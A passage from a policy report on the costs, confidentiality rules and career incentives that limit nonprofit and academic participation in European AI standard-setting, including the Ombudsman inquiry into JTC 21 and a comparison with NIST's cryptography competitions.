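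A nonprofit with a single office in Brussels would pay €640, or nothing if NBN accepted it as a defender of consumers, and would have a say in one country's position. Opening offices in five more countries to join their committees would cost far more than any fee. Abolishing fees in every country would save the firm about €4,000 a year and the nonprofit at most €640, but the firm would still have a say in six countries and the nonprofit in one.

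There are partial ways round this. The Annex III organisations can join any CEN or CENELEC technical committee or working group without applying, according to ECOS's *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025), so an expert who works for one doesn't need a national office. At ISO and IEC, these organisations have to apply to each committee separately, and the committee votes on whether to admit them. Nonprofits in different countries can also agree on a set of comments and submit them through their own national bodies, which costs little in fees but requires someone to coordinate the work. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation, already belongs to NEN's AI committee and to JTC 21, according to Tadema.

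Tax rules can widen the cost gap between companies and nonprofits. AFNOR and the European Commission both point out that French companies can claim their spending on standards work under the national research tax credit. A nonprofit that pays no corporation tax would probably get little from this credit.

### A three-year budget

The cost of taking part for three years is:

cost = fees + (trips × cost per trip) + (share of full-time work × yearly salary with overheads × 3)

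The salaries and travel costs below are round guesses for a research nonprofit in western Europe, and readers can substitute their own. The hours and number of trips are based on what each role requires.

- **Fees:** €1,350 a year, which is DIN's price for one or two seats, taken as an annual charge. Over three years this comes to €4,050.
- **Cost per trip:** €1,500 for a plenary in Europe, made up of €350 for travel, €800 for five nights in a hotel and €350 for meals and local transport. A plenary on another continent costs €3,000.
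- **Salary with overheads:** €100,000 a year for a full-time post. This assumes gross pay of €65,000, about 20 per cent more for the employer's social contributions, and a little over a quarter on top of that for office space, equipment and management.
- **Commenter:** one day a month, or 5 per cent of full-time work, and no trips. The commenter joins a mirror committee and so pays the fee.
- **Active expert:** nine hours a week, or 22.5 per cent of a 40-hour week, with two trips a year in Europe.
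- **Editor:** half-time on average over the three years, with two trips a year in Europe and two to other continents.

For the active expert, six trips at €1,500 come to €9,000, and 22.5 per cent of €100,000 for three years comes to €67,500. With the fee, the total is €80,550.

| Cost over three years | Commenter | Active expert | Editor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fees | €4,050 | €4,050 | €4,050 |
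| Travel | €0 | €9,000 | €27,000 |
| Salary with overheads | €15,000 | €67,500 | €150,000 |
| Total | €19,050 | €80,550 | €181,050 |
| Fees as a share of the total | 21% | 5% | 2% |

Salary makes up about four fifths of the cost in every column. Waiving the full fee would cut the cost of an active expert by 5 per cent and that of an editor by 2 per cent, which is less than the likely error in the salary estimate.

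This result doesn't depend much on the guesses. If a full-time post cost only €50,000 a year, the active expert's total would fall to €46,800, with salary still making up 72 per cent and the fee about 9 per cent. The fee would equal the value of the commenter's time only if a full-time post cost €27,000 a year, and the value of the active expert's time only if it cost €6,000.

Fees can be a large share of the total cost when someone does very little work in an expensive committee. At INCITS's product passport rates, a nonprofit would pay $2,500 a year in fees for a commenter. If a full-time post cost $100,000, the commenter's time would cost $5,000, so the fee would be a third of the total. A large company that sent someone for one day a month would pay more in fees ($8,500) than for that person's time.

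Cheaper travel would help more than waiving the membership fee, at least for editors, whose trips cost nearly seven times as much as the fee. In the European Commission's survey, 57 per cent of national bodies said they allow people to join meetings online or in hybrid form. An active expert who never travelled would save €9,000 over three years but would probably lose some influence. BSI covers travel and subsistence, but not time, for volunteers who represent consumers, according to the British safety charity RoSPA. As there is no fee in Britain, such support would cover about 12 per cent of an active expert's costs on the figures above.

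### Whether waiving fees would change who takes part

The budget suggests that fee waivers alone would bring in few active experts and hardly any editors. An organisation that can pay €76,500 for an expert's time and travel can usually pay the €4,050 fee as well, and waiving the fee doesn't help if the organisation can't afford the time and travel.

The European Commission's survey found that the main barrier to taking part in standards work is financial. It drew 210 usable responses, 161 of them from companies, unions, universities and other groups with an interest in standards, and was supplemented by 20 interviews. Participants wanted funding for the costs of attending European and international meetings as well as for fees, and many thought that extra funding would also ease their shortage of time and staff. Nonprofits can often use money to relieve a lack of time, by hiring staff. This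 is less true of very small firms. Every one that answered named lack of time or too many meetings as an obstacle, and according to the survey, money alone would probably not solve this.

Some evidence points the other way. Lower fees were among the most popular suggestions in the Commission's survey. In *Question écrite n° 14849*, the French member of parliament Pierre Léautey told the industry minister, without citing a study, that committees on petroleum products had lost members faster since the 2009 decree allowed them to charge fees. But by his own account membership had already been falling for years, and the decree exempted public researchers.

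Comparing countries doesn't settle the question either. Luxembourg, where taking part was free, had 239 registered experts in November 2016, or around 400 per million inhabitants. Belgium, which charges, reports more than 3,000 committee members, or around 250 per million. Free access may have helped Luxembourg, but small countries would tend to have more experts per head anyway, because they have nearly as many committees to follow as large ones. The two countries' standards bodies may also count people differently.

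The best reason to take fees seriously is that employers treat them differently from salaries, although the budget counts both alike. If an employer lets a researcher with a permanent job spend a day a month on a mirror committee, nobody has to approve new spending for that time, because the researcher already has a salary. But somebody has to approve an invoice for the fee, perhaps in a department with no budget for standards. Without the salary, the commenter's cost over three years falls from €19,050 to €4,050, all of which is the fee. The fee is also the only remaining cost for an active expert who attends every meeting online.

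If the employer refuses, the researcher has to pay €1,350 a year to do unpaid work. Some people would do it, but many would reasonably decline. The rules of SMPTE, which writes standards for film and television, exempt educators, retirees and volunteers who support themselves from paying. SMPTE expects people who work in the industry to pay, and hopes that their employers will reimburse them.

This problem affects a fairly narrow group: staff at private institutes, people with no institution behind them, and American academics whose universities won't pay for a membership. Researchers at public institutions in Germany and France don't face it, and neither does anyone in Britain or Ireland. For those affected, a waiver could decide whether they join, and it would cost little. Paying DIN's basic charge for 100 people would take €135,000 a year, about the cost of one and a third full-time posts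 on the assumptions above. Nobody seems to know whether 100 qualified people would use a waiver, and most of them would probably become commenters, since a waiver gives them no extra hours.

A waiver also helps only organisations that know about it. In the European Commission's survey, 35 per cent of the companies, unions and other groups that responded did not know of any steps their national body took to make access easier. INCITS asks applicants for documents that justify a waiver of its product passport fee, and it reports the outcome only to the applicant, so a small nonprofit cannot look up whether similar groups usually receive waivers.

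## Paid access to standards and confidentiality of drafts

Standards bodies sell most of their finished texts. Participants may not share drafts with outsiders or reveal which person or company took which position in a meeting. Only the price is a matter of money, though people often treat these restrictions as one problem of "closed" standards. A researcher who has bought every published AI standard still can't read the drafts that will replace them, and joining a committee would let the researcher read drafts but not publish them.

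### What finished standards cost

ISO sets its prices largely by length, and its AI standards have generally sold for between 100 and 200 Swiss francs each. A researcher who wanted to compare how they treat risk might start with ISO/IEC 42001 on management systems, at about 200 francs, and ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management, at about 130. The second builds on ISO 31000, the general risk standard, which costs about another 100. Three further documents, on impact assessment, the AI life cycle and the robustness of neural networks, would add 450 francs at a guessed price of 150 each, bringing the total to about 900. The other prices are rounded and date from around 2025.

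The set costs about 900 francs, which is less than DIN's fee for one year and about 1 per cent of the three-year cost of an active expert. That price is unlikely to deter anyone with a grant for standards work. It matters more to people who need to look at a standard once, such as a student deciding whether to get involved or a reviewer checking a paper's account of one clause. A licence normally covers a single user, so five colleagues who wanted to discuss the set would pay about 4,500 francs.

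Researchers can read some of this material more cheaply. ISO's website shows the scope and definitions of its standards for free, and ISO gives away a few of the documents it publishes with IEC, including ISO/IEC 22989 on AI terminology. Many university libraries subscribe to standards databases. Each national body sells the same European standards at its own price, and the Estonian body, EVS, is well known for charging a fraction of what DIN or BSI does.

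Some organisations, including ETSI, publish their standards for free, so anyone can download ETSI's 2025 specification on baseline security for AI systems. The bodies that are cheapest to join do not always charge the least for their standards.

| Body | Taking part, for a university | Reading the standards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BSI | Free | Paid |
| DIN | Free for public research institutions | Paid |
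| ITU | 3,975 francs a year | Mostly free |
| ETSI | Annual dues | Free |
| IEEE | $40 in 2026 for the design automation committee | Mostly paid, but free for a series on AI ethics |
| IETF | No membership fee | Free, including drafts |
| NIST (guidelines) | Free to comment | Free |

### The Public.Resource.Org ruling

In 2018 Public.Resource.Org, an American nonprofit that puts legal texts online, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on tests for nickel in products that touch the skin. An Irish nonprofit, Right to Know, joined the request. The Commission refused, saying that release would harm the commercial interests of the standards bodies that sell these texts. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal (case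 C-588/21 P).

The Court reasoned that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law because firms that follow it gain a legal advantage, the presumption of conformity. Under the rule of law, people must be able to find out what the law is. The EU's regulation on access to documents lets the Commission withhold a text to protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, and the Court found that there was.

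People gained a right to obtain the text of harmonised standards from the Commission. The court did not decide whether standards bodies can hold copyright in those standards, so people gained no clear right to put the text on their own websites.

European officials have described the scope of the ruling differently. Guillaume Roty, who heads the Commission's standards policy unit, told a hearing in March 2026 that, according to the Court, standards should be "public, free, and accessible". His remark is recorded in the highlights of the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body (EESC, 2026). This is a broad summary of a case about four documents that the Commission had refused to release. In its reply to the Ombudsman a few weeks earlier, the Commission read the ruling more narrowly. It accepted that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, but argued that a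 standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal has cited it.

The narrower reading fits the Court's argument fairly well, since an uncited standard gives nobody a presumption of conformity. But under it, the public is entitled to read a standard for free only after the committee has finished it, when outside criticism can no longer change that edition.

In December 2024, ISO and IEC sued the Commission in the General Court (case T-631/24) over its release of harmonised standards that reproduce their international texts. The case could affect AI standards because JTC 21 adopts some of SC 42's documents as European standards. If the Commission cited one of them, it would be citing text that belongs largely to ISO and IEC, which do not write at the Commission's request and sell the same text worldwide. This argument is weaker for EN 18286 because JTC 21 wrote it for the AI Act.

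### How to read EN 18286 for free

EN 18286 was on sale for about three months before it was cited. By the Commission's account of the ruling, the citation made the standard part of EU law, and the Commission has since had to disclose the text on request.

A researcher can ask the Commission for access to documents, naming the standard and the decision that cited it. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can extend this once by the same period. If it refuses, the applicant has 15 working days to ask it to reconsider (a "confirmatory application" in EU law) and can then go to court or to the Ombudsman.

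Only EU citizens, EU residents and organisations based in the EU have a right to request standards this way. The Commission may answer other people but doesn't have to, so a researcher in London or Boston might do better to have a colleague in Dublin file the request. The regulation also leaves copyright rules in place, so the applicant can read the standard, analyse it and quote short passages, but would take a legal risk by posting the whole document. A cited standard may also refer to other standards that the Official Journal has not cited, and the ruling doesn't clearly cover those.

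A single reader can get the text for free after waiting a few weeks, but public debate is harder because each participant may have to make a separate request.

In the United States, federal agencies often make a private standard binding by referring to it in a regulation, a practice called incorporation by reference. ASTM International and two other private standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org for posting such standards. In September 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington held that posting them for non-commercial purposes was fair use, a defence to copyright infringement. An American nonprofit may therefore republish such a standard if it can get a copy, whereas a European one can demand a copy but may not be free to republish it.

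Few AI standards have this status in the United States, so the ruling doesn't help much with SC 42's documents. American researchers benefit more from NIST, whose AI Risk Management Framework anyone may download, copy and criticise.

### The rule against sharing drafts

Citation does not affect access to drafts. Under the "document availability policy" in CEN and CENELEC's internal regulations, working documents "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating" in their work. The committee's newsletter describes its ongoing projects as subject to confidentiality requirements, so it would be unwise to treat the policy as optional, even though "should" introduces a recommendation rather than a requirement in the standards themselves.

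The phrase "bodies cooperating" covers national bodies and their mirror committees as well as the working group, so an expert can discuss a draft with a colleague who sits on a mirror committee but not with one who doesn't. In Britain, where joining a mirror committee is free, the simplest way to consult a colleague about a draft may be to have the colleague join too.

According to the European Commission, CEN and CENELEC tightly control access to JTC 21's documents. The files are stored on an online platform that CEN shares with ISO, and each reader needs a personal login. Only a limited number of Commission officials may have one. In February 2026, five people in the AI Office unit that supervises the Act had access, along with a few elsewhere in the Commission.

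A new expert can wait months for the same access. One nonprofit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about waiting nine months for documents, which is about a quarter of the time EN 18286 took from request to publication. During such a wait, an expert may formally be a member but can't prepare for a meeting or check whether the group has already rejected an idea, and outsiders can't supply the documents. There don't seem to be any figures on how long experts usually wait, but a funder paying for a one-year post would be wise to ask the national body about access before the contract starts.

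### The rule against naming participants

CEN and CENELEC also have a code of conduct, which the chair or convenor presents at the start of each meeting. Participants agree to reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants" when they use meeting information that is not in the official minutes, unless they have consent. The rule resembles the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

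An expert may therefore be able to tell an interviewer that some members opposed a numerical threshold for accuracy, but is not allowed to add that one of them worked for a company that would have failed to meet it. The exception for official minutes is of little use to the public because the minutes are not public either.

The code applies to other people's identities, so experts can still say that they are members. Nor does it forbid a company to announce its own position. In principle, a committee could publish a good deal about its members with their agreement.

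Even insiders lack some of this information. The membership list on JTC 21's platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. A consultant nominated by DIN therefore looks the same on the list as a German professor, whoever is paying the consultant. This is one reason people still dispute how many members come from industry.

### What contributors may still publish

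When experts write text for a European standard, CEN and CENELEC acquire the rights to exploit it for the benefit of their national members. According to the European Commission, the policy lets the original copyright holder, such as a researcher who contributed a test method, keep using the contribution, provided that this "does not adversely affect the exploitation of the common work".

This condition allows most academic publishing. A researcher could publish a paper that explains a robustness test, release code that runs it, and teach it to students. These uses differ from a standard, and a company that needs the standard for compliance would still buy it. Posting a nearly complete copy of the clause under the title "free alternative to prEN 18229" would be much harder to defend. Cases in between are unclear, such as a technical report that repeats several pages of the contribution word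 for word.

It is safest for researchers to publish a method before submitting it to a working group. They then have a dated public record to show the group. The method can also go through peer review before the committee discusses it, which may help persuade sceptical members. NIST's zero drafts similarly let the public read and criticise a text before a standards body takes it over.

Publishing first takes time, and a journal may take longer to review a paper than the committee allows for a draft. If a journal or university owns some of the rights, the researcher also needs permission before giving the same wording to CEN and CENELEC. Publishing first protects only what the researcher wrote alone. Any improvements the group makes to the method belong to the shared draft, and the confidentiality rule covers them until the enquiry.

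### What the rules prevent in practice

*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that JTC 21's draft on bias, prEN 18283, went out for public comment in October 2026 and will help determine how developers test AI systems for bias. The article discusses Facebook's delivery of job adverts. An investigation by the campaign group Global Witness found a large gender gap in who saw the adverts. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights then found their delivery discriminatory in February 2025, as did France's equalities regulator that October.

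Suppose an expert in the working group had wanted to know, in early 2026, whether the draft's tests would have detected that gap. The natural approach would have been to post the relevant clause and invite people who had studied the adverts to try the test, but the rule on working documents would have prevented this. The expert could only have tried the test alone or with help from other members.

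Showing the draft to a colleague privately would also have been a breach. Pasting the clause into a commercial chatbot probably is too, because it gives the text to an outside company. The expert could more safely have asked a general question, such as whether comparing selection rates would reveal bias in the delivery of adverts. A general question is often enough for a statistical point, but it works less well when the problem is in the exact wording, as it often is in a standard.

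The expert also could not have written a useful paper about the clause. Even if a journal had accepted a citation to a confidential document, readers could not have checked the source. Since October, researchers have been able to get the draft through a national body and cite it by number and date. They still have to mention that the text may change, and some national bodies remove drafts from their websites when the enquiry closes.

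An expert would find it difficult to prove their contribution even after the standard is published. A European standard doesn't list its authors, and the comments and minutes that could show who proposed a clause stay on the platform. A convenor could write a letter for the expert, but an outside reader can't check it against the record. This matters for academic careers and for funders, who may have to take a grantee's word for what the grant achieved.

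### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In December 2024, while finishing its report on the AI standards, Corporate Europe Observatory tried to get more of this information published by sending questions to the Commission. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) defended the process as transparent, citing the World Trade Organization's principles for international standards and the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct, which is also the source of the rule against naming participants. The Commission said that members could see the minutes and the participant list, but that data protection and copyright prevented wider circulation.

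In May 2025 the group formally requested the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which drafted EN 18286. The Commission answered in August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations. The group did not file a confirmatory application, so the Commission never had to reconsider. Some officials could read JTC 21's files on the platform, so if the group had pursued the request, a court might have had to decide whether the Commission "holds" a document that its staff can open on somebody else's system.

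By then the group had already complained to the European Ombudsman, on 16 July 2025. The complaint, case 2025/1974/MIK, asked for four changes:

- publication of the experts' affiliations
- a duty on consultants to name their clients
- publication of minutes and working documents
- a better balance of interests on the committees.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that CEN and CENELEC would have to make technical choices and also "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. She found it hard to reconcile recent case law with the Commission's claim that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. She asked to inspect the committee's membership list and confidentiality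 rules.

The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that minutes, agendas and experts' contributions are not part of EU law, and that the Public.Resource.Org ruling therefore creates no overriding public interest in releasing them. It concluded that it had to refuse because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, did not accept that the ruling had settled this. In her letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had taken no position on documents from the drafting process. Her reading seems the better one, because the Court was asked about finished standards, and a public interest in the minutes could rest on other grounds, such as showing who influenced a rule that affects fundamental rights. She asked for a meeting by mid-June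 to discuss the Commission's legal means of demanding more openness.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and was working to increase civil society participation. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make those bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. She announced the result two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

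The complaint therefore failed to establish wrongdoing by the Commission, but it had some success in prompting suggestions from the Ombudsman. The suggestions aren't binding, and they concern the Commission, which doesn't write the confidentiality rules. The inquiry also took 14 months, and by the time it ended, CEN and CENELEC had adopted EN 18286 and the Official Journal had cited it.

The Commission has some influence over CEN and CENELEC. Its request for the AI standards already requires them to report every six months, including on how they have helped different groups take part. In a future request, the Commission could ask for members' affiliations or for public summaries of the main disputes. They can decline a request, so the Commission would have to negotiate, but they would have good reason to accept because their standards gain legal force through the Commission.

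### Whether the secrecy is necessary

A good reason for the rule on names is that it lets people speak candidly. In a closed meeting, an engineer may admit that a competitor's test is better, or that their employer's product would fail it. If the remark could appear in a newspaper, the engineer might read out a company position instead. The rule can also protect independent experts, particularly junior ones who criticise a firm that might later employ them.

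This argument is much weaker for drafts and affiliations. A draft clause doesn't show who proposed it, and publishing a list of members with their employers wouldn't reveal what any of them said. The IETF publishes its drafts, and most of its discussions take place on public mailing lists under people's own names. It still produces standards, and some large companies take part. Its participants may be less candid than they would be in private, and its standards don't create a presumption of conformity under EU law, but its experience makes it hard to believe that standards work requires closed drafts.

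The other main defence of confidentiality is that national bodies could lose sales if a nearly final draft were free. This risk is real, because a late draft might satisfy firms that only want a general idea of the requirements, although firms that have to demonstrate compliance need the final text. An early draft full of disputed wording is a poor substitute for the standard, and minutes are no substitute at all. The commercial argument is therefore a weak reason to keep minutes and membership lists private, although the Commission relied on it for the minutes.

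The Commission had a stronger objection to adopting the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that this requirement would exclude companies that provide AI systems, whose technical knowledge the committee needs. That is a reason not to exclude people with conflicts, but Corporate Europe Observatory was also asking for disclosure. A committee could let an AI developer's employee take part and still publish the employee's affiliation.

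A more practical objection to open drafts is that someone has to deal with the responses. The risk management draft drew more than 1,300 comments from inside the system alone. If thousands of outsiders sent proposals at every stage, the editors might never finish. CEN and CENELEC could avoid some of this work by publishing drafts without promising to answer comments before the enquiry. Outsiders could then discuss a draft among themselves, and members could bring the best points into the group.

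Open review can find flaws that years of earlier review missed, as it has in cryptography. NIST chooses new encryption methods through public competitions in which anyone may try to break the candidates. One candidate, SIKE, had reached the fourth round when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, two researchers in Belgium, broke it in 2022 with about an hour's computation on an ordinary processor. Tests of AI systems probably need similar scrutiny, because developers have a reason to look for easy ways to pass them. A closed group of capable experts may find many of these loopholes, but it excludes outsiders who might find others.

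CEN and CENELEC point out that they have done more to inform the public about the AI standards than they usually do. JTC 21 has a website and a LinkedIn group, and its inclusiveness newsletter had about 500 subscribers. These help people follow the timetable and learn how to take part, but they can't replace the drafts. ETUC also warns that the newsletter does not represent the official position of the bodies it covers.

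The rules may change. The European Commission presented the problem to national governments in October 2025, in *Public Access to Standards* (2025), and a year later it proposed a regulation to replace the one that has governed European standards since 2012. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), a commentary for the open-source group OpenForum Europe, lists access to harmonised standards among the problems that prompted the revision. The proposal includes new requirements on transparency and inclusivity.

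The proposal would also let other standards organisations contribute to European standardisation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). This could make drafts easier to access if it brought in organisations that already publish theirs. The European Parliament and national governments still have to agree on the text, which will probably take longer than JTC 21 needs to finish the first AI Act standards. Researchers who want to influence drafts of those standards before the enquiry will have to work under the present rules.

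## Academic credit and career incentives

Committee work produces very little that universities reward. A researcher who has the time, a free seat and access to the drafts may still reasonably decide that another paper would do more for their career. Nonprofits have a related problem, because their funders want to see results, and it is hard to prove who changed a standard.

### What universities count as credit

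Academic credit is a record of achievements that strangers can check, mainly papers that carry the researcher's name, citations to those papers, and grants. University committees use this record to decide on appointments, promotion and tenure (a permanent post). *Academic career progression* (Glendinning, 2026) describes the number of peer-reviewed papers in high-ranking journals as a common requirement. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Universities Take Promising Steps to Reward Research that Benefits Society* (2023), promotion policies often focus on citation counts and publication metrics and give too little recognition to work that affects policy.

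Work on a standard adds almost nothing to a researcher's publication record. If a researcher proposes a robustness test to a working group, the group might halve the number of trials, remove a dataset that one firm objects to, and add an exception for simple systems. Whether or not these changes improve the test, the researcher can no longer present it as their own work. Academics who use the test cite the standard by its number, so nobody's citation count goes up.

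The slow pace of standards work is also a problem. A paper submitted in May to NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, can appear that December. EN 18286 took more than three years, which is longer than many postdoctoral contracts. Standards also don't go through academic peer review, which promotion committees rely on to judge quality. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Spring 2026 Bulletin* (2026), reporting on a meeting of university leaders, lists developing standards among the kinds of scholarly work that often fall outside peer review.

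Some standards bodies do name the people who did the work:

| Standards | Who the document names |
| --- | --- |
| CEN, CENELEC, ISO and IEC | The committee only |
| IEEE | Members of the working group and people who voted |
| IETF | The authors or editors, on the first page |
| Chinese national standards | The main drafters, in the foreword |

ISO and CEN could therefore print names, at least for experts who agreed. Naming the editor would help, though a list of 80 names would not help anyone much.

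Researchers can also get some credit if a standard cites their papers, but this doesn't happen often. Up to the end of 2017, three quarters of the roughly 250,000 references in ISO's standards were to other ISO standards, and only about a quarter of the standards cited any scientific paper. ISO has no formal process for suggesting papers and prefers short bibliographies, so researchers usually have to be on the committee to get their work cited. Papers that standards cite receive more citations than similar papers, but this may be because committees choose papers that are already well known.

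### Why scientists join committees or stay away

In *Why researchers aren't standardizing*, Blind and Gauch (2007) analysed answers from more than 500 researchers in the European Union and reported that very few took an active part in standards work. Most of the later evidence comes from Germany, and much of it from a single employer, the Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing (BAM).

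Blind, Pohlisch and Zi (2018), in *Publishing, patenting, and standardization*, surveyed 129 researchers at BAM about why they do each. Publishing was a baseline activity, and researchers patented mainly because they hoped for commercial use. They worked on standards mostly because they found it interesting or worthwhile in itself. The barriers came mostly from the activities themselves or the system around them.

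Interviews with 27 researchers in Germany, held in 2018 and 2019, give a clearer picture of the barriers. ISO standards cited papers by all 27, but only about 60 per cent were permanent members of a committee. Several said that colleagues gave standards work little recognition, and one blamed this partly on the lack of named authors. Others had no time or no money for it, and one found the meetings boring and full of hair-splitting. Those who took part wanted people to use their methods, or valued what they learned from industry and government. All 27 had already reached senior positions. The interviewers looked for people with many cited papers, which partly explains this, but it also fits the idea that committee work is easier to justify once a career is secure.

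A researcher's employer seems to matter a great deal. Research institutes that belong to German ministries produce a negligible share of the country's scientific papers, but about 20 per cent of the German papers that ISO standards cite. Their subjects, such as measurement and product safety, are closer to standards than most university research is, but these institutes also often pay for travel and let staff do committee work during office hours, and some treat it as one of their main duties.

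These findings may understate how much credit matters, because people who do unrewarded work probably care least about the reward, and those who would have joined if it had helped their careers are harder to study. Nobody seems to have run a similar survey of AI safety researchers. Many of them chose the field because they worry about harm from AI, so they may have plenty of intrinsic motivation. However, a university machine learning group is much less likely than BAM to regard standards as part of its job.

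In a newer survey, *The role of research and other inputs for the development and impacts*, Blind and Kromer (2025) asked experts already on committees at DIN what they wanted from research. They received almost 3,000 responses, most of them from industry. Respondents rated research as most important for measurement and testing standards, with quality and environmental standards close behind. They saw free access to scientific insights as the main benefit. This helps the companies, but the academics who provide the insights get little in return.

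### Whether standards work displaces publishing

Zi and Blind (2015), in *Researchers' participation in standardisation*, compared the publication records of more than 600 BAM researchers with their committee memberships. Researchers who produced more high-quality scientific papers, which universities reward most, were less likely to sit on a committee. Those who wrote more technical and industry-oriented publications were more likely to sit on one, and so were those with higher academic qualifications.

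This doesn't prove that committee work took time away from better papers. Researchers with practical interests may write fewer papers for leading journals whether or not they join a committee. Blind, Krieger and Pellens (2022), in *The Interplay Between Product Innovation, Publishing, Patenting, and Developing Standards*, found no significant link between publishing and developing standards among companies. But a company can give the two tasks to different people, so this result doesn't show whether committee work reduces an individual researcher's publishing.

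If an active expert's nine hours a week come entirely out of research, someone who would have finished four papers in three years will finish roughly three. A professor with 100 papers would hardly notice the loss, but a postdoc might lose a quarter of the record that decides their next job. A commenter who spends one day a month would lose only about a fifth of a paper over the same period.

Committee work may make up for some of the publishing time it takes. Researchers in the German interviews met future collaborators on committees, and some experts publish papers about a standard they helped to write. This probably works best for people who already research testing or regulation. For a machine learning theorist, most of the hours would be time taken away from publishing.

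### Attempts to give researchers credit

The European Commission took up the problem in March 2023, two months before it requested the AI standards. Its *Code of Practice on standardisation in the European Research Area* (2023) recommends that universities encourage researchers to join technical committees and recognise this work in career development and research assessment. The Commission acknowledged that most standards don't name their authors, which makes the standards' influence hard to track through citations. It suggested that institutions also use written self-assessments to put metrics in context. Universities are free to ignore these recommendations.

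*Knowledge Gaps and Contents Maps* (Kosova, 2025) reports survey answers about 66 institutions, nearly all in Europe. Respondents gave their staff's awareness of standardisation practices an average of 2.5 out of 5. About 44 per cent of the institutions had a formal strategy or policy on standardisation, but very few of these included incentives for staff. Hardly any institution had formally adopted the code. The survey went out largely through a network of technology transfer professionals, who help universities put research to use, so an average university may well do worse.

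In a larger survey, the European Commission's *R&I stakeholders respond to Commission survey* (September 2025), 61 per cent of 336 respondents had used or planned to use the Commission's codes of practice. The question covered four codes, only one of them on standards, so the figure does not show how many respondents had used that one. More than half had not heard of the codes before the survey. Neither survey shows that anyone has been promoted because of standards work.

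National research assessments can give some credit for work on standards. Britain's Research Excellence Framework, which helps decide how much public research money each university gets, accepts many kinds of output. A university could in principle submit a standard that contained original research, but it would have to explain what its own researcher had contributed. A standard fits more naturally in an impact case study, which describes how research changed something outside academia. In the 2021 exercise, a department with 30 full-time researchers submitted 75 outputs but only three case studies. A researcher whose standards work became a case study would be valuable to the department, but few researchers can benefit in this way.

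In 2020, Germany's Joint Science Conference, a body of the federal and state governments, added standardisation to its indicators of how research reaches practice, but the core indicators remained publications, patents and spin-off companies. In the United States, the National Academies' *Rethinking Researcher Assessment and Incentives at U.S. Academic Institutions* (2026) describes a workshop about institutions that have tried or adopted broader criteria. Such criteria would help a standards expert only if the promotion committee knew what an editor or convenor does.

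HSbooster.eu, an EU-funded service, advises research projects on standards. Caetano and Amirabdollahian's *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation* describes how it put KINAITICS, a project on AI and cybersecurity, in touch with suitable working groups and experts. MobiSpaces, which works on transport data, received a report with recommendations on standards and data policy. This kind of help saves newcomers time, and a project that has promised its funder some work on standards can list it among its results. However, the recommendations from HSbooster's 2024 workshops on AI do not mention career credit. The *Scoping study for supporting the development of a code of practice*, which informed the Commission's code, also found that exploratory research and formal standardisation are hard to synchronise, which advice alone won't change.

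Certificates and awards are easy to give out, but a hiring committee is unlikely to have heard of them. A named role, such as editor or convenor, is probably worth more because it shows outsiders that other experts trusted this person to run something. But an editor may have to work half-time for years to earn that credit, and ordinary working group members get nothing similar.

### What NIST's cryptography competitions offered

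Cryptographers have had much better reasons to work on standards. In 1997 NIST invited designs for a new encryption standard, and it accepted 15 candidates from around the world. In 2000 it chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Daemen was also on the team that won a later, similar NIST competition for hash functions, which produce short fingerprints of data. In 2017 NIST received 82 submissions for encryption that can resist quantum computers.

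Each team had to submit a full specification, working code and an analysis of the design's security. NIST published the accepted designs with their authors' names, and anyone could try to break them. NIST held conferences where teams and critics presented results, then issued public reports explaining which candidates it was keeping. Teams could make limited changes between rounds, but the design remained recognisably theirs.

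People who broke a design got credit as well. In 2022 Ward Beullens showed how to recover a secret key for Rainbow, a digital signature finalist, in a weekend on a laptop. Castryck and Decru's attack on SIKE won the best paper award at Eurocrypt, a leading cryptography conference, in 2023. An expert who finds an equally serious flaw in a JTC 21 draft can have it fixed, but can't publish a paper about the draft before the enquiry.

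The competitions were slow. NIST called for quantum-resistant designs in December 2016 and published the first standards in August 2024, which was more than twice as long as EN 18286 took. The wait hurt careers less because researchers could publish at every stage. Even teams that lost in the first round had a paper, and a junior researcher could publish one good attack and leave. NIST's staff also managed the process and wrote the final standards, which spared most participants years of meetings about wording.

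NIST offered no prize money, and most participants already had jobs at universities or companies. Cryptographers could also earn respect by publishing attacks in journals and at conferences long before NIST held its first competition. A standards body that copied the competition format in a field without that culture might get fewer entries and far fewer attacks.

### Whether AI safety has anything similar to submit

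AI safety researchers already produce work that could enter such a competition, including tests of robustness, measures of bias, and monitors designed to detect harmful behaviour. The field also rewards attacks. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine new defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. They broke six completely and one partly, and their paper won an award at ICML, another leading machine learning conference.

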